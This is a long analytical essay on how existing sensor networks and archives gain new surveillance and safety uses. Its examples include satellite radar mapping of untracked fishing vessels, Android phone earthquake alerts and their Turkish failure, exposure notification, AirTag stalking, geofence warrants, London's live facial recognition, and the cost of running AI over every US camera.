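Detection errors probably make the estimated share of untracked vessels too low. To estimate the false detection rate, Paolo and colleagues chose waters where they expected almost no untracked ships and counted every non-broadcasting detection there as false, which gave a rate of at most 2%. False detections are all counted as untracked vessels because they never broadcast, but they would make up only about 4% of the roughly 30,000 untracked vessels at any moment. Missed vessels have a larger effect. The method detects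 over 95% of vessels longer than 50 meters and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 meters, but it misses most of those under 15 meters, and small boats are less likely to have AIS.

The range of 72% to 76% understates the uncertainty. It shows only how the result changes if fishing vessels make up one third or two thirds of the sample used to calibrate the fourth step. It doesn't cover other errors, such as mistaking fishing vessels for something else in Southeast Asia, where few of them broadcast.

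The untracked vessels were not necessarily operating illegally, since many had no duty to broadcast, and others may have sent signals that satellites could not pick up in crowded waters or that a government kept from the public. But some patterns are suspicious. The densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019 was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, with about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometers. It peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. Most of that fishing had stopped by the time the study appeared, so a monitoring system started then would have found little of it.

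Later studies have applied the method to marine protected areas. Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, found that counting untracked vessels raised the estimated amount of fishing in coastal protected areas by 28%. They detected industrial fishing in 47% of these areas in data from 2022 to 2024, and two-thirds of the vessels were untracked. The untracked share was the same outside protected areas, according to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*. Two-thirds is slightly less than the three-quarters found for 2017 to 2021, perhaps because more vessels now broadcast their positions, or because the two studies counted differently.

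*Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (2025), published in the same month, found one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometers in such areas when a satellite passed, nine times fewer than in unprotected national waters. Even in these areas, public tracking missed almost 90% of the vessels that radar detected, the University of Wisconsin–Madison reports. The low density seems to contradict the 47% figure, but the two are compatible because the 47% includes areas with weak rules and counts any area where a vessel appeared at least once in three years. The disagreement is about why strictly protected areas have so few vessels. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness mattered more than its legal category, so some of these areas may have few vessels because few boats ever went there. The radar images alone cannot settle this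 because they show only where vessels were.

### Reach into the past

People who know how others watch them can change what they do. A captain who doesn't want to appear on a public map can switch off the AIS transmitter, but in 2018 no captain could prepare for the map of fishing along the world's coasts that appeared in 2024. Ship detection by radar was publicly known, so a careful captain could have guessed that someone might make such a map one day, though few would have had a reason to act on the guess.

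Crews that fish untracked now have more reason to avoid detection by satellite, and the study mentions weaknesses they could exploit. For example, boats are harder to detect when they are less than a kilometer apart or made of wood or fiberglass. Images from 2017 to 2021 may therefore give a more accurate account of untracked fishing than images taken after the study was published, even if the satellites and models get better.

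The argument is weaker for Hamburg. Face recognition was already well known in 2017, and rioters who expected police cameras had covered their faces. The passengers at the eight railway stations had not covered theirs, because they had nothing to hide from. In both archives, only some of the people recorded, perhaps a minority, had hidden from the older method by turning off a transmitter or wearing a mask, so a later tool mostly reaches people who never thought about it.

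A camera that people know about may deter a crime, but a tool invented afterwards can only help solve it. The tool may still affect later conduct. Once people learn that recordings can be searched with future tools, they can be sure of avoiding such a search only by staying off camera. Caspar feared that some would stay away from peaceful demonstrations for this reason, but he had no evidence that this had happened in Hamburg, and it would be hard to measure.

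A new tool can analyze only recordings that still exist, so the retention period also determines how many successive models an owner can try on each recording. If a clearly better model comes out every six months, the average number of new models released while a recording exists is the retention period divided by six months.

| Retention period | Example | New models during that time, on average |
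|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Flock's default | 0.04 |
| 30 days | Flock's former default | 0.16 |
| 5 years | The period of the fishing study | 10 |
| 6 years | Planet's archive in early 2023 | 12 |

If a new model arrives every six months and recordings are deleted after a week, about one in 26 of the recordings made since the last model still exists when the next one arrives. If recordings are kept for six years, the owner can search each one with a dozen successive models, and the twelfth may detect something the first eleven missed.

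The limit depends on the copy that lasts longest, though. That may not be the original, as with the Tehran footage on Israel's servers. Railway operators normally have no reason to keep a week of station video for years, but in Hamburg the police took copies as evidence. The Senate told Schneider and Özdemir that these would be kept until the G20 investigations were over. Footage of everyone who took a train that week was therefore kept longer because of the riot.

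Interpreting old recordings usually requires other records, such as the AIS signals for the ships, the wind data and social media posts for the balloon, and the named photographs for the faces in Hamburg. Some of these records arrive later, so an old recording can reveal more even if the models do not improve. If the police had kept the face database, they could have matched a person they first photographed in 2030 to a station platform in July 2017, even with 2018 software.

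## What have software updates made of phones people already owned?

Phones are by far the largest installed sensor network. Each contains a motion sensor, several radios, a microphone, cameras and a satellite positioning receiver, and the company that writes the operating system can find new uses for these parts after the phone is sold. Apple and Google can add a function to hundreds of millions of phones with one update, and most owners never notice it. By comparison, the Hamburg police took eight weeks to load part of their recordings into a face recognition program.

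### Earthquake alerts

An accelerometer measures changes in a phone's movement, mainly so that the screen turns when the owner tilts it. Google's *Earthquake detection and early alerts, now on your Android phone* announced that the accelerometer would also serve as a small seismometer. California's warning system had more than 700 seismometers, but Google thought many other places could not build such a network. Detection began in 2020, and alerts based on it began in New Zealand and Greece in April 2021.

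Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, a study mostly by Google staff, describe how it works:

1. A phone that is charging and lying still monitors its accelerometer. If the readings change suddenly, it sends them to Google with an approximate location.
2. A server compares the pattern of shaken phones with the pattern that an earthquake at a given place and time would produce. A passing truck shakes one street, while an earthquake reaches phones one after another as its waves spread.
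3. If a possible earthquake explains the pattern well enough, the server estimates its location and magnitude and predicts how strongly the ground will shake elsewhere.
4. For magnitudes of 4.5 and above, Google sends alerts. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for weak shaking. "Take Action", for moderate shaking or worse, fills the screen and makes a loud noise even on a silenced phone.

The warning can arrive before the strongest shaking because an alert crosses the internet in a fraction of a second, while seismic waves are much slower. The fast P waves, which do little damage, travel at about 6 kilometers per second, and the destructive S waves at about 3.5. If the alert goes out *t* seconds after the earthquake starts, someone *d* kilometers away gets roughly *d*/3.5 − *t* seconds of warning. With *t* = 6, that is 51 seconds at 200 kilometers, 15 at 75 kilometers and none at 20,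 so the people closest to the earthquake, who usually need the warning most, get the least.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) evaluated the first three years of the Android earthquake warning system. The system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent about 18 million alerts a month across 98 countries. Of the people who gave feedback, 36% had received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025) reports that the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, and that only three were false. Thunder caused two of them, and the third came from another alert that made many phones vibrate at once. The count ends before February 2025, when Google apologized for a false alarm in Brazil.

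Google estimates that the number of people with access to any earthquake warning grew from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion in 2025 (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). In October 2026 it extended its Android alerts from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 (Kerns, 2026, *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*).

### The night the alerts failed

On February 6, 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southeastern Turkey at 4:17 a.m. Most people were asleep, so only a Take Action alert would have woken them. Google sent 469 of these alerts, according to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. About half a million people got the quieter alert. The server had estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, which corresponds to less than a ten-thousandth of the energy released. After a second large earthquake that day, 8,158 phones received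 a Take Action alert. More than 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes.

The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three causes that Google later identified. The program assessed too short a stretch of data to capture the earthquake's full strength. It included too many phones with unreliable readings. The weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which disturbed the measurements. Google corrected all three and ran the new program on that morning's data. It generated 10 million Take Action alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million Be Aware alerts.

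The phones and the shaking were the same, so the difference between 469 and 10 million came entirely from software. It directly measures the phones' latent capability, but under favorable conditions, because Google had changed the program after studying this earthquake.

Later earthquakes were fairer tests. On April 23, 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul. Two official seismic stations were within 30 kilometers of the epicenter, compared with 560 phones that detected the shaking. The first alert went out less than six seconds after the earthquake began, and more than 16 million users received alerts. (Google's earlier account gave eight seconds and 11 million alerts.) Mousavi and colleagues calculate that 90% of the people in the shaken area could have received a timely alert if they had an Android phone online, with a median warning of 56 seconds.

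These figures are for weak shaking. About 8 million people felt at least moderate shaking, and only 117,000 of them were in areas that received a Take Action alert, which came 7 to 18 seconds too late. The program's magnitude estimate had stopped rising at 6.04, so the program made the danger zone too small. Most of the 8 million did get the ordinary notification, which was useful at lunchtime but, according to the study, would not have woken most of them at night.

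The system underestimated an aftershock that came two minutes after the main earthquake. Other agencies measured it at magnitude 4.7 to 5.9, but Google's program estimated 4.13, which was below the threshold for an alert. One likely reason is that the system had fewer working sensors, because people had picked up their phones to read the first warning and a phone can't work as a seismometer while someone is holding it.

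Venezuela's earthquakes of June 24, 2026, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, offer better evidence that the correction worked for large events. Google alerted 11.4 million people, 1.4 million of them with the stronger alert, and gave them between a few seconds and two minutes of warning, according to BBC News Mundo's *Millones de teléfonos recibieron alerta sobre terremotos en Venezuela* (2026). The country has no national warning system. The count does not show how many people in the danger zone should have received the stronger alert but did not. Two days later, the confirmed death toll was over 900, according to Geo News' *How some Venezuelans' smartphones warned of quake* (2026).

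An alert also helps only if the person who receives it can act on it. Of the users who described their response after the Marmara earthquake, 21% took cover, 25% passed the warning on and 18% did nothing. These users chose to answer the survey, so the true share who took cover is probably lower.

In 2023 Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well" in Turkey. It published its account of the failure more than two years later. Outsiders could hardly have learned the facts sooner because Google held the data. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worries that some governments will decide they don't need their own warning system because Google has one. Those governments would then depend on a company that decides for itself when to disclose a failure.

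Earthquake Network, an app that has operated since 2013, used phones this way before Google did. It monitors the accelerometers of charging phones. In the earthquake that Google's program misjudged, the app gave up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*. But people have to find and install the app, while Google's version came to most Android phones as part of the basic software, switched on by default.

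### Exposure notification

On May 20, 2020, Apple and Google released software that let phones record which other phones had been nearby, as Gurman and De Vynck (2020) reported in *Apple, Google's COVID-19 tracing tool is one big step closer*. The software used Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones. In *Exposure Notification API launches to support public health agencies*, Google stressed that the companies had built a tool for health agencies to use in their own apps, not an app itself.

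The design kept the record of encounters on the phone. Once the owner switches the function on, the phone regularly broadcasts a random identifier, and nearby phones store it. If the owner tests positive and agrees to report it, the phone uploads the keys that generated its recent identifiers. Other phones download the list of such keys, as 9to5Mac described, check it against the identifiers they have stored, and warn their owners of any match. Because each phone does this check itself, neither the companies nor the health agency receives a list of who met whom.

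The system works only when both people in an encounter use it. If half the population uses it and people mix at random, a quarter of encounters are between two users. If a third uses it, the share is a ninth. The share is higher when users tend to meet other users, as when families or offices join together.

Health authorities in 28 American states and at least 38 countries introduced digital COVID-19 exposure notification systems, according to *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*. *Use of Digital COVID-19 Exposure Notifications at a Large Gathering* reports that people had activated Washington State's system more than 3.92 million times by April 2023. Users reported about 230,000 positive cases, which led to an estimated 1.94 million warnings, or about eight per case.

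The largest estimate of its effect comes from England and Wales. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that the app's contact tracing prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in the year from September 24, 2020, with plausible ranges of 450,000 to 1.4 million cases and 4,600 to 13,000 deaths. Even the low end would be a large benefit from a radio that people already carried. Because prevented infections can't be observed, the estimates depend on assumptions about how much people reduced risky contacts after a warning and how many would have learned of their exposure anyway.

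The benefit was much smaller in Canada. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that the app averted at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most. The monthly figure for infections is about a fortieth of the British estimate. Canada's smaller population and different epidemic explain part of the gap, but such an app also depends on people getting tested and reporting the result.

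The Canadian researchers had to adapt their method to apps "for which limited data are available". The data are limited because of the apps' privacy design. A central database of encounters would have let researchers determine far more precisely whether the warnings worked, but it would also have let police or a later government look up who had met whom.

The update reached phones quickly, but health services took longer to use it. The app in England and Wales launched four months after Apple and Google released their software, and Washington's system launched more than six months after.

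### Finding keys and following people

An iPhone update in September 2019 introduced Apple's Find My network, which uses other people's iPhones to find lost devices. A lost device sends out a Bluetooth signal even when it has no internet connection. Any iPhone that passes by can pick up the signal, encrypt its own location and send it to Apple's servers, without its user doing or learning anything. Only the lost device's owner can decrypt the location.

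In April 2021 Apple began selling the AirTag, a $29 disc that people attach to keys or luggage. It has no satellite receiver or mobile connection and relies on nearby iPhones for both. A stalker could now follow someone by hiding an AirTag in their car or bag, and the victim's own iPhone could help report its location.

In 2022 Vice obtained 150 reports from eight American police departments that mentioned AirTags. In 50 of them, women had called the police after their phones notified them of a tag that was not theirs, and half of these women suspected a particular man, such as a former partner. The reports probably understate the problem because they depend on victims discovering the tag, and Android phones at first did not notify their owners.

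The encryption kept locations from Apple, but it could not protect people from being tracked by a tag's owner. Apple had anticipated some misuse. From the start, an iPhone warned its owner if an unknown AirTag was traveling with them, and a tag away from its owner for three days made a sound. In June 2021 Apple shortened the three days to a random time between 8 and 24 hours. That December it released an Android app for finding unknown tags, but users had to install it and start each scan. Google began adding automatic warnings to Android in July 2023, more than two years after the AirTag went on sale. In May 2024 the two companies launched a shared standard that extended the warnings on both systems to other makers' trackers. These countermeasures also reached existing devices as software.

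### Google's record of where people had been

Google's Location History gave users a private map of the places they had visited and stored the data on Google's servers. By 2019, it could record a phone's position to within about 20 meters every two minutes, and hundreds of millions of people had turned it on, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

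Police found they could use this store to look for unidentified suspects. They used geofence warrants, court orders for data on every device in a given area at a given time, to ask Google whose phones had been near a crime. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in May 2019, for instance, they drew a circle with a 150-meter radius that also included homes, businesses and a church. Google gave them data on fewer people at each stage and finally named three. EFF notes that Google had to search the accounts of all users with a location record to produce the first list.

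Google counted 982 geofence warrants in the United States in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020. The number grew almost twelvefold in two years as more police learned they could request this data, without any comparable improvement in phones or in the search itself.

In December 2023 Google announced that it would move the location records to users' own devices, and since July 2025 it has been unable to carry out geofence searches. When the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that a geofence request counts as a search under the Constitution, Google, which had received almost all such requests, no longer had the data. Police can still buy location data from brokers or obtain a court order identifying every phone that connected to a particular mast, and many other apps keep their own records. These sources are more scattered than Google's records were, so searching them is likely to miss more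 people.

### Little of this needed better AI

None of these four functions depended much on better AI models, so predictions based on progress in AI would have missed them. The earthquake system still used classic signal-processing rules in 2025, according to The Decoder, although Google was adding AI forecasting. Exposure notification compares lists of numbers, the Find My network relays encrypted positions, and a geofence search selects rows from a table by place and time.

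Software still mattered, as Google's rerun of the Turkish earthquake shows, but so did the ability to distribute it widely. Earthquake Network had a working method eight years before Google sent its first alerts from phone data, but it lacked Google's control over a billion or more phones and what they do by default.

The company's choice of where to store the data, rather than the quality of anyone's model, then determined who else could use it. Location History and exposure notification both recorded sensitive facts about where people had been or whom they had been near. Google kept Location History on its servers, and police came to search it thousands of times a year. Exposure notification data stayed on the phones, so police had no central store to search.

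Despite these cases, models may still be important for other sensors. Phones record shaking, radio contact and coordinates as numbers that simple programs can interpret, so companies could use them early. A program needs a much better model to spot one person handing something to another in street video, and phones hold plenty of material that is also hard to interpret, such as their owners' photographs and voice messages. Keeping this material on the phone protects it from a warrant served on the company, but the company can change this with another update.

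## What keeps a better model from becoming a working capability?

Google could turn phones into seismometers quickly because it controlled the whole system, from the accelerometers to the server and the alert on the screen. Few camera owners have that much control, and a better model removes only some of the obstacles they face, which include streets without cameras, unconnected recorders, objections from residents and too few officers.

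### Blind spots and bad pictures

London's Metropolitan Police bring their own cameras to compare faces in the street with a watchlist. Usually a van carries the cameras and computers, but in a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, the force mounted cameras on lampposts instead, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. London's streets already had plenty of CCTV cameras, but these often point down at people too steeply for reliable matching, which is probably one reason the police don't use them for this.

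POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, also names crowds and old custody photographs as causes of errors.

Coverage is also thin. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs every deployment, about 240 between January and August, most of them four to six hours long. The cameras scanned an estimated 4.0 million faces in that time. London has about nine million residents, so most of them did not pass one of the cameras.

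Better models can use a wider range of pictures, as NIST's video tests showed, and POST mentions that training on blurred and partly hidden faces could help further. They still can't find a person on a street that had no camera.

### Footage that nobody has connected

The Irish Times reports that most surveillance networks mix many generations of cameras. This slows down officials trying to secure a network as much as those trying to search it.

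When the need is urgent enough, police can gather scattered footage anyway. In October 2026, French police were drawing on 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of the daily surveillance news digest Crow's Nest. A body that already owns the cameras mainly needs software. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that Sydney's city council has proposed adding AI to its public CCTV network, and that the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, plans AI analysis of CCTV footage despite a tight budget.

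Owning footage doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long trial in London in which 814 officers wore body cameras and recorded 12,212 hours of video, which prosecutors and other investigators were often unable to view. The AI tools that researchers have since studied in police departments analyze only the sound.

Better models may help with the work of connecting old recorders, if the owners agree.

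### Bandwidth and computing power

A high-definition camera typically produces about 4 megabits per second, or 43 gigabytes a day. Sending all of that to a central server is expensive for a city with thousands of cameras, and copying old recordings is slow. The Hamburg police needed eight weeks to load 17 terabytes into their face recognition program. At that pace, the footage from the underground, which they left out, would have taken another nine months.

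Software can avoid much of this traffic. If a small computer next to the camera turns one frame per second into an embedding, it sends only about 177 megabytes a day, less than a two-hundredth of the video. But the model then has to run on cheap hardware, and Cavasin and colleagues warn that current vision-language models need a lot of memory and computing power, which is a particular problem on devices spread across a camera network.

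Developers are also finding ways to use a large model less often. Cavasin and colleagues cite a method that first splits a video into segments of related footage and then queries the model once per segment. On one collection of violent scenes, this cut the number of queries from 146,449 to 5,340.

Computing power is already only a small obstacle for some archives. After the London trial, the Met announced plans to buy around 20,000 body cameras. If each records as much as the cameras in the trial did, they will produce 300,000 hours of video a year. Every system that Mustafa and Husain tested needed less than 39 seconds to process a minute of video, so 22 copies running day and night could keep up. Progress in AI reduces this obstacle more directly than any other, and the price of computing is also falling.

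### False alarms

Suppose a system scans 1 million faces a day, ten of which belong to wanted people. It catches nine of them, but it also wrongly flags one face in 100,000, or about ten innocent people a day. Just under half of its roughly 19 daily alerts are right.

Now the city connects more cameras, and the system scans 100 million faces a day with the same ten wanted people among them. It still catches nine, but it flags 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is right. The software is as accurate as before. Only the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything scanned, has changed. To restore the original share of correct alerts, the city would need software that produces one-hundredth as many false alarms.

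Police in London have published enough figures to set beside this.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Right alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, few cameras | 1 million | 9 | 10 | – |
| Example, many cameras | 100 million | 9 | 1,000 | – |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,067 | 10 | 962 |
| Met, January to August 2026 | About 4.0 million | About 2,350 | 13 | About 1,230 |
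| Railway stations, February to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

More than 99% of the Met's alerts were right. Its software was better than the example's, with one false alert per 310,000 faces in 2026. But even with the example's error rate, the Met would have had 40 false alerts, and 98% of its alerts would have been right. Most of the difference comes from how often people on the watchlists passed the cameras. About one face in 1,700 set off a correct alert. The Met sends its cameras mostly to crime hotspots, and its watchlists hold 15,000 to 19,000 people, including some who are not wanted but have to obey court-imposed conditions.

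The Met's alerts were nearly all correct, but similar software has worked much less well for the railway police. British Transport Police uses an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that the Met had helped to have independently tested. By June it had produced one alert, which was wrong, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. At the Met's rate, the same number of faces would have produced about 190 correct alerts. By September the force had scanned over 500,000 faces and spent about £320,000 without an arrest that came directly from the system, Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Its watchlist may have been much shorter than the Met's, or wanted people may avoid big stations with police at the barriers. The force extended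 the trial to November and to the Underground, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

The length of the list also matters, because the software compares every face with every entry. If false matches are spread evenly over these comparisons, which is a simplification, the Met's software would produce about one false alert per 500 million faces when searching for only ten people, and one per 330 or so when searching all 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. The example is therefore probably too pessimistic for a handful of targets, provided the pictures are as good as the Met's.

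Police do search the national database after an incident, using a picture from CCTV or a phone. The system lists the most similar faces and an operator checks them. Forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches in 2024, according to POST. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that in January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary more than 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. POST links the wrongful arrest of an Asian man that month to such a search, and adds that 2025 tests of a commonly used algorithm found more false matches for Black and Asian faces.

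Live alerts have done less damage, partly because the officer can compare the picture with the person on the spot. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that its system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers didn't stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The force says no false alert has ever led to an arrest. But South West Londoner reports that officers held one man, Shaun Thompson, for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

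Eight of those ten people were Black. The Met says in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that this is a very small sample and that the imbalance is not statistically significant. The claim about significance holds if about half of the people scanned were Black. If a quarter were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 2,400 times. To settle this, the Met would have to publish the racial makeup of the people its cameras scanned.

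It would also be useful to know how many wanted people the system misses, but the log contains only alerts. The Met used the same similarity threshold, 0.64, in every deployment through August. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts and more misses, and the published figures include the false alerts but not the misses.

Even so, the share of the Met's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner, though changes to thresholds and watchlists may explain part of the drop.

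Searches for behavior are much further from this standard. The most selective model that Cavasin and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 6% of the frames that did not show the crime. At one frame per second, that would be about 5,200 false flags per camera per day. Newer models are far better, but reaching one false flag per camera per day would require an error rate about 5,000 times lower than 6%. False flags matter much more when a city's cameras are meant to raise the alarm by themselves than when a detective searches one street for one afternoon.

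### Somebody to act on the result

The Croydon cameras were mounted on lampposts for six months and could have run day and night, but the Metropolitan Police switched them on only when officers were nearby to stop people. Police made 173 arrests in 24 operations, one every 35 minutes, which means the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or a little over 2% of the period. More than 470,000 people walked past in that time and there was one false alert, so errors don't explain why the cameras were usually off.

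The force also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5%, but it compares Croydon only with its own previous year. The cameras ran 2% of the time, so it is hard to say how much they contributed. When the monitoring group Statewatch asked about the evaluation, the Met referred the group to an annual report due around October 2026.

At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, cameras at four sites produced 221 alerts in two days. Officers made 129 arrests and took no action on 76 alerts. Each stop takes several officers a good while, so a city-wide system sending alerts around the clock would soon produce more than officers could handle.

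People are also needed earlier, to check what a model produces. Cavasin and colleagues' most reliable model processed footage in about 15% of its playing time, but that figure excludes the time people spend checking flagged frames, and the researchers warn that constant checking can use up the time saved. Mustafa and Husain's best system attributed 28% of spoken passages in police video to the wrong person, so an officer who wants to use the transcript as evidence has to listen to the recording again.

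Better models reduce checking and wasted stops, but they don't add officers. Police can partly get around this by using facial recognition where an officer is already present. In November 2026 the Met began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can photograph suspects on their phones without consent and compare them with a million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026).

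### How Yahya Sinwar stayed hidden

Israel took a year to find Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader who planned the attack of October 7, 2023, although it had the sensors, staff and motive. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, set up a cell solely to find him. The CIA formed a task force, and the United States supplied ground-penetrating radar to map tunnels, according to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald. Defense Minister Yoav Gallant pushed for fuel deliveries to Gaza to keep the phone networks running so that Israel could go on listening. Israel and its allies also used gait analysis, software that recognizes people by how they walk, to look for Sinwar's long stride in crowds, The Irish Times reported.

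In the first weeks Sinwar still used phones in the tunnels, and the spy agencies overheard some calls but could not locate him. Then he gave up electronic communication and sent handwritten notes through a chain of couriers, a system he had developed in prison, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Israel Hayom (2024).

The tunnels also protected Sinwar. *Tunnel networks, intelligence failures, and military precision* (Ilnai, 2025) describes how little Israeli intelligence knew about those under Khan Younis, his home city. It expected the leaders to be 60 to 70 meters down, but they were at about 15 meters, in tunnels that were almost all connected. In January 2024 the army worked out that 17 shafts controlled the area and found 14 of them. One of the missing three was under a house that soldiers had searched while Sinwar hid below. By the time another unit reached the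 hideout through the tunnels, he had left, disguised as a woman.

Mohammed Deif, who commanded Hamas's military wing, had shared that hideout, but he came above ground far more often. This allowed intelligence agencies to locate him, and an airstrike killed him in July 2024. The comparison suggests that Sinwar's discipline mattered more than any weakness in Israel's software. Although the surveillance failed to find Sinwar, it greatly slowed his replies to mediators, which had once come within days, and made it harder for him to direct his commanders.

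The army destroyed most of the tunnels in one neighborhood of Rafah and forced the fighters there to the surface. On October 16, 2024, a soldier saw somebody in black run into a building 300 meters away, in an area that civilians should have left. Trackers found a fresh shoe print inside. Soldiers fired on four men that afternoon, and a tank shelled the house one of them had fled to. A drone filmed him in his last minutes with a scarf over his distinctive ears, and the soldiers didn't learn who he was until the next day. The military described it as a chance encounter, but Ilnai's sources object that months of pressure had left him nowhere else to go.

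A better model would not have helped underground, where Israel had almost nothing recording, but it might have helped on the surface. The soldier noticed a person running where nobody should have been, and language search can look for that kind of behavior in drone video. Such a search would also have raised false alarms. The battalion's commander recalled soldiers who mistook a horse's tail for a hostage waving for help.

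Other countermeasures work only against a particular generation of software. Researchers in Las Vegas hid a car from Flock's plate readers by wrapping it in specially designed patterns, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). This worked only with the windows covered, according to the report it links to. A vendor can train its software on such patterns. Staying out of view is much harder to counter, but few people can hide as Sinwar did, and most have no reason to.

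### Public and political resistance

Opposition removes sensors or access to them, and no model can directly make up for that. In November 2026, the council of Bath, Maine, voted 8–1 to ban license plate readers, although the city had none. The same month, Ventura, California, voted 5–2 to end its contract for 23 Flock cameras, and Pasadena decided not to renew its own. Police in Plymouth, also in the US, unplugged their Flock cameras after the council voted to end the contract.

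Opinion in London is harder to read. The Met says that 85% of Londoners support its use of live facial recognition. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which a majority raised concerns, including errors, racial bias and privacy. Both can be true, since a person may want the police to use the system to catch a rapist and still worry about what else they will use it for.

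Better models weaken the objection that facial recognition makes mistakes, and politicians use this. London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a member moved a motion in favor of the technology, which cited just 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025. But someone who objects to the police being able to find anybody at all has more reason to worry about a system that never makes mistakes. Critics who rely mainly on accuracy will probably lose the argument.

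### Do organizations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that human and organizational change will do more than model capability to determine how fast AI has its effects. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they think the time institutions need to reorganize around it slows its effects.

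Policing offers a good deal of evidence that a better model is not enough to create a working capability. Only 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition by March 2026, years after the software was good enough for the Met. The Croydon cameras were off 98% of the time. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomized trial of a tool that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, in which officers took as long as before to finish their reports.

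One reply is that a single vendor or agency can connect many networks at once, so most of the organizations involved don't have to change. Flock's updates reached thousands of police departments that had only signed a contract. The British government is buying 40 vans to bring live facial recognition to every regional force. Crow's Nest reports that the immigration agency ICE pays AT&T millions for phone records. A contract like that spares an agency from building its own network.

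A productivity boom requires most firms to change how they work, but a new surveillance power over a whole society may require only one capable agency, so its arrival depends on the fastest organization rather than the typical one. Israel's hunt through Tehran's cameras did not depend on whether the average police force had learned to use AI. Careless use also takes less organizational change than careful use. Mustafa and Husain report that two American police departments routinely used a system that analyzes body-camera sound although nobody had assessed its accuracy.

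The other reply is that AI agents can now do much of the integration work. To connect an old recorder, somebody has to identify its video format, write a converter and match its clock to those of other cameras. Agents often finish programming jobs of this kind that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. Integration is easy to check, because a person can see whether the video arrives with the right time on it.

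An AI agent can write a converter for incompatible camera systems in an afternoon, so a city that owns a dozen of them is much easier to search than it was two years ago. A detective who has to collect footage from fifteen shops benefits less, because each shopkeeper still has to hand it over.

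## How far ahead can such a jump be forecast?

AI companies publish their prices, and researchers have tracked those prices for years. This makes the cost of running a model over a sensor network easier to forecast than how well the model will work or when someone will connect it to the cameras.

### The price of watching every American camera

Dwarkesh Patel worked out in March 2026, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, what it would cost to run a model over every security camera in the United States. The calculation has four steps:

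1. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a program that takes one frame every ten seconds collects 3.15 million frames a year from each camera.
2. Each frame comes to about 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process data and companies bill for it. One camera therefore produces 3.15 billion tokens a year.
3. Patel puts the price of a fairly good open-source model that accepts images at 10 cents per million tokens, which makes about $315 a year per camera.
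4. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion. Patel rounds it to $30 billion.

Flock charged $2,500 a year for a plate reader in 2021, about eight times what Patel's model would cost per camera.

Two figures in Stanley's 2025 article provide a check. The technologist Simon Willison calculated in December 2024 that Google's Gemini could analyze 68,000 photographs for $1.68. Stanley estimated that video would cost roughly 10 cents an hour. The table applies these prices to the same 100 million cameras, with some changes to Patel's assumptions.

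| Assumption | Per camera per year | All cameras per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras, the IHS Markit count for 2018 | $315 | $22 billion |
| One frame every second | $3,150 | $315 billion |
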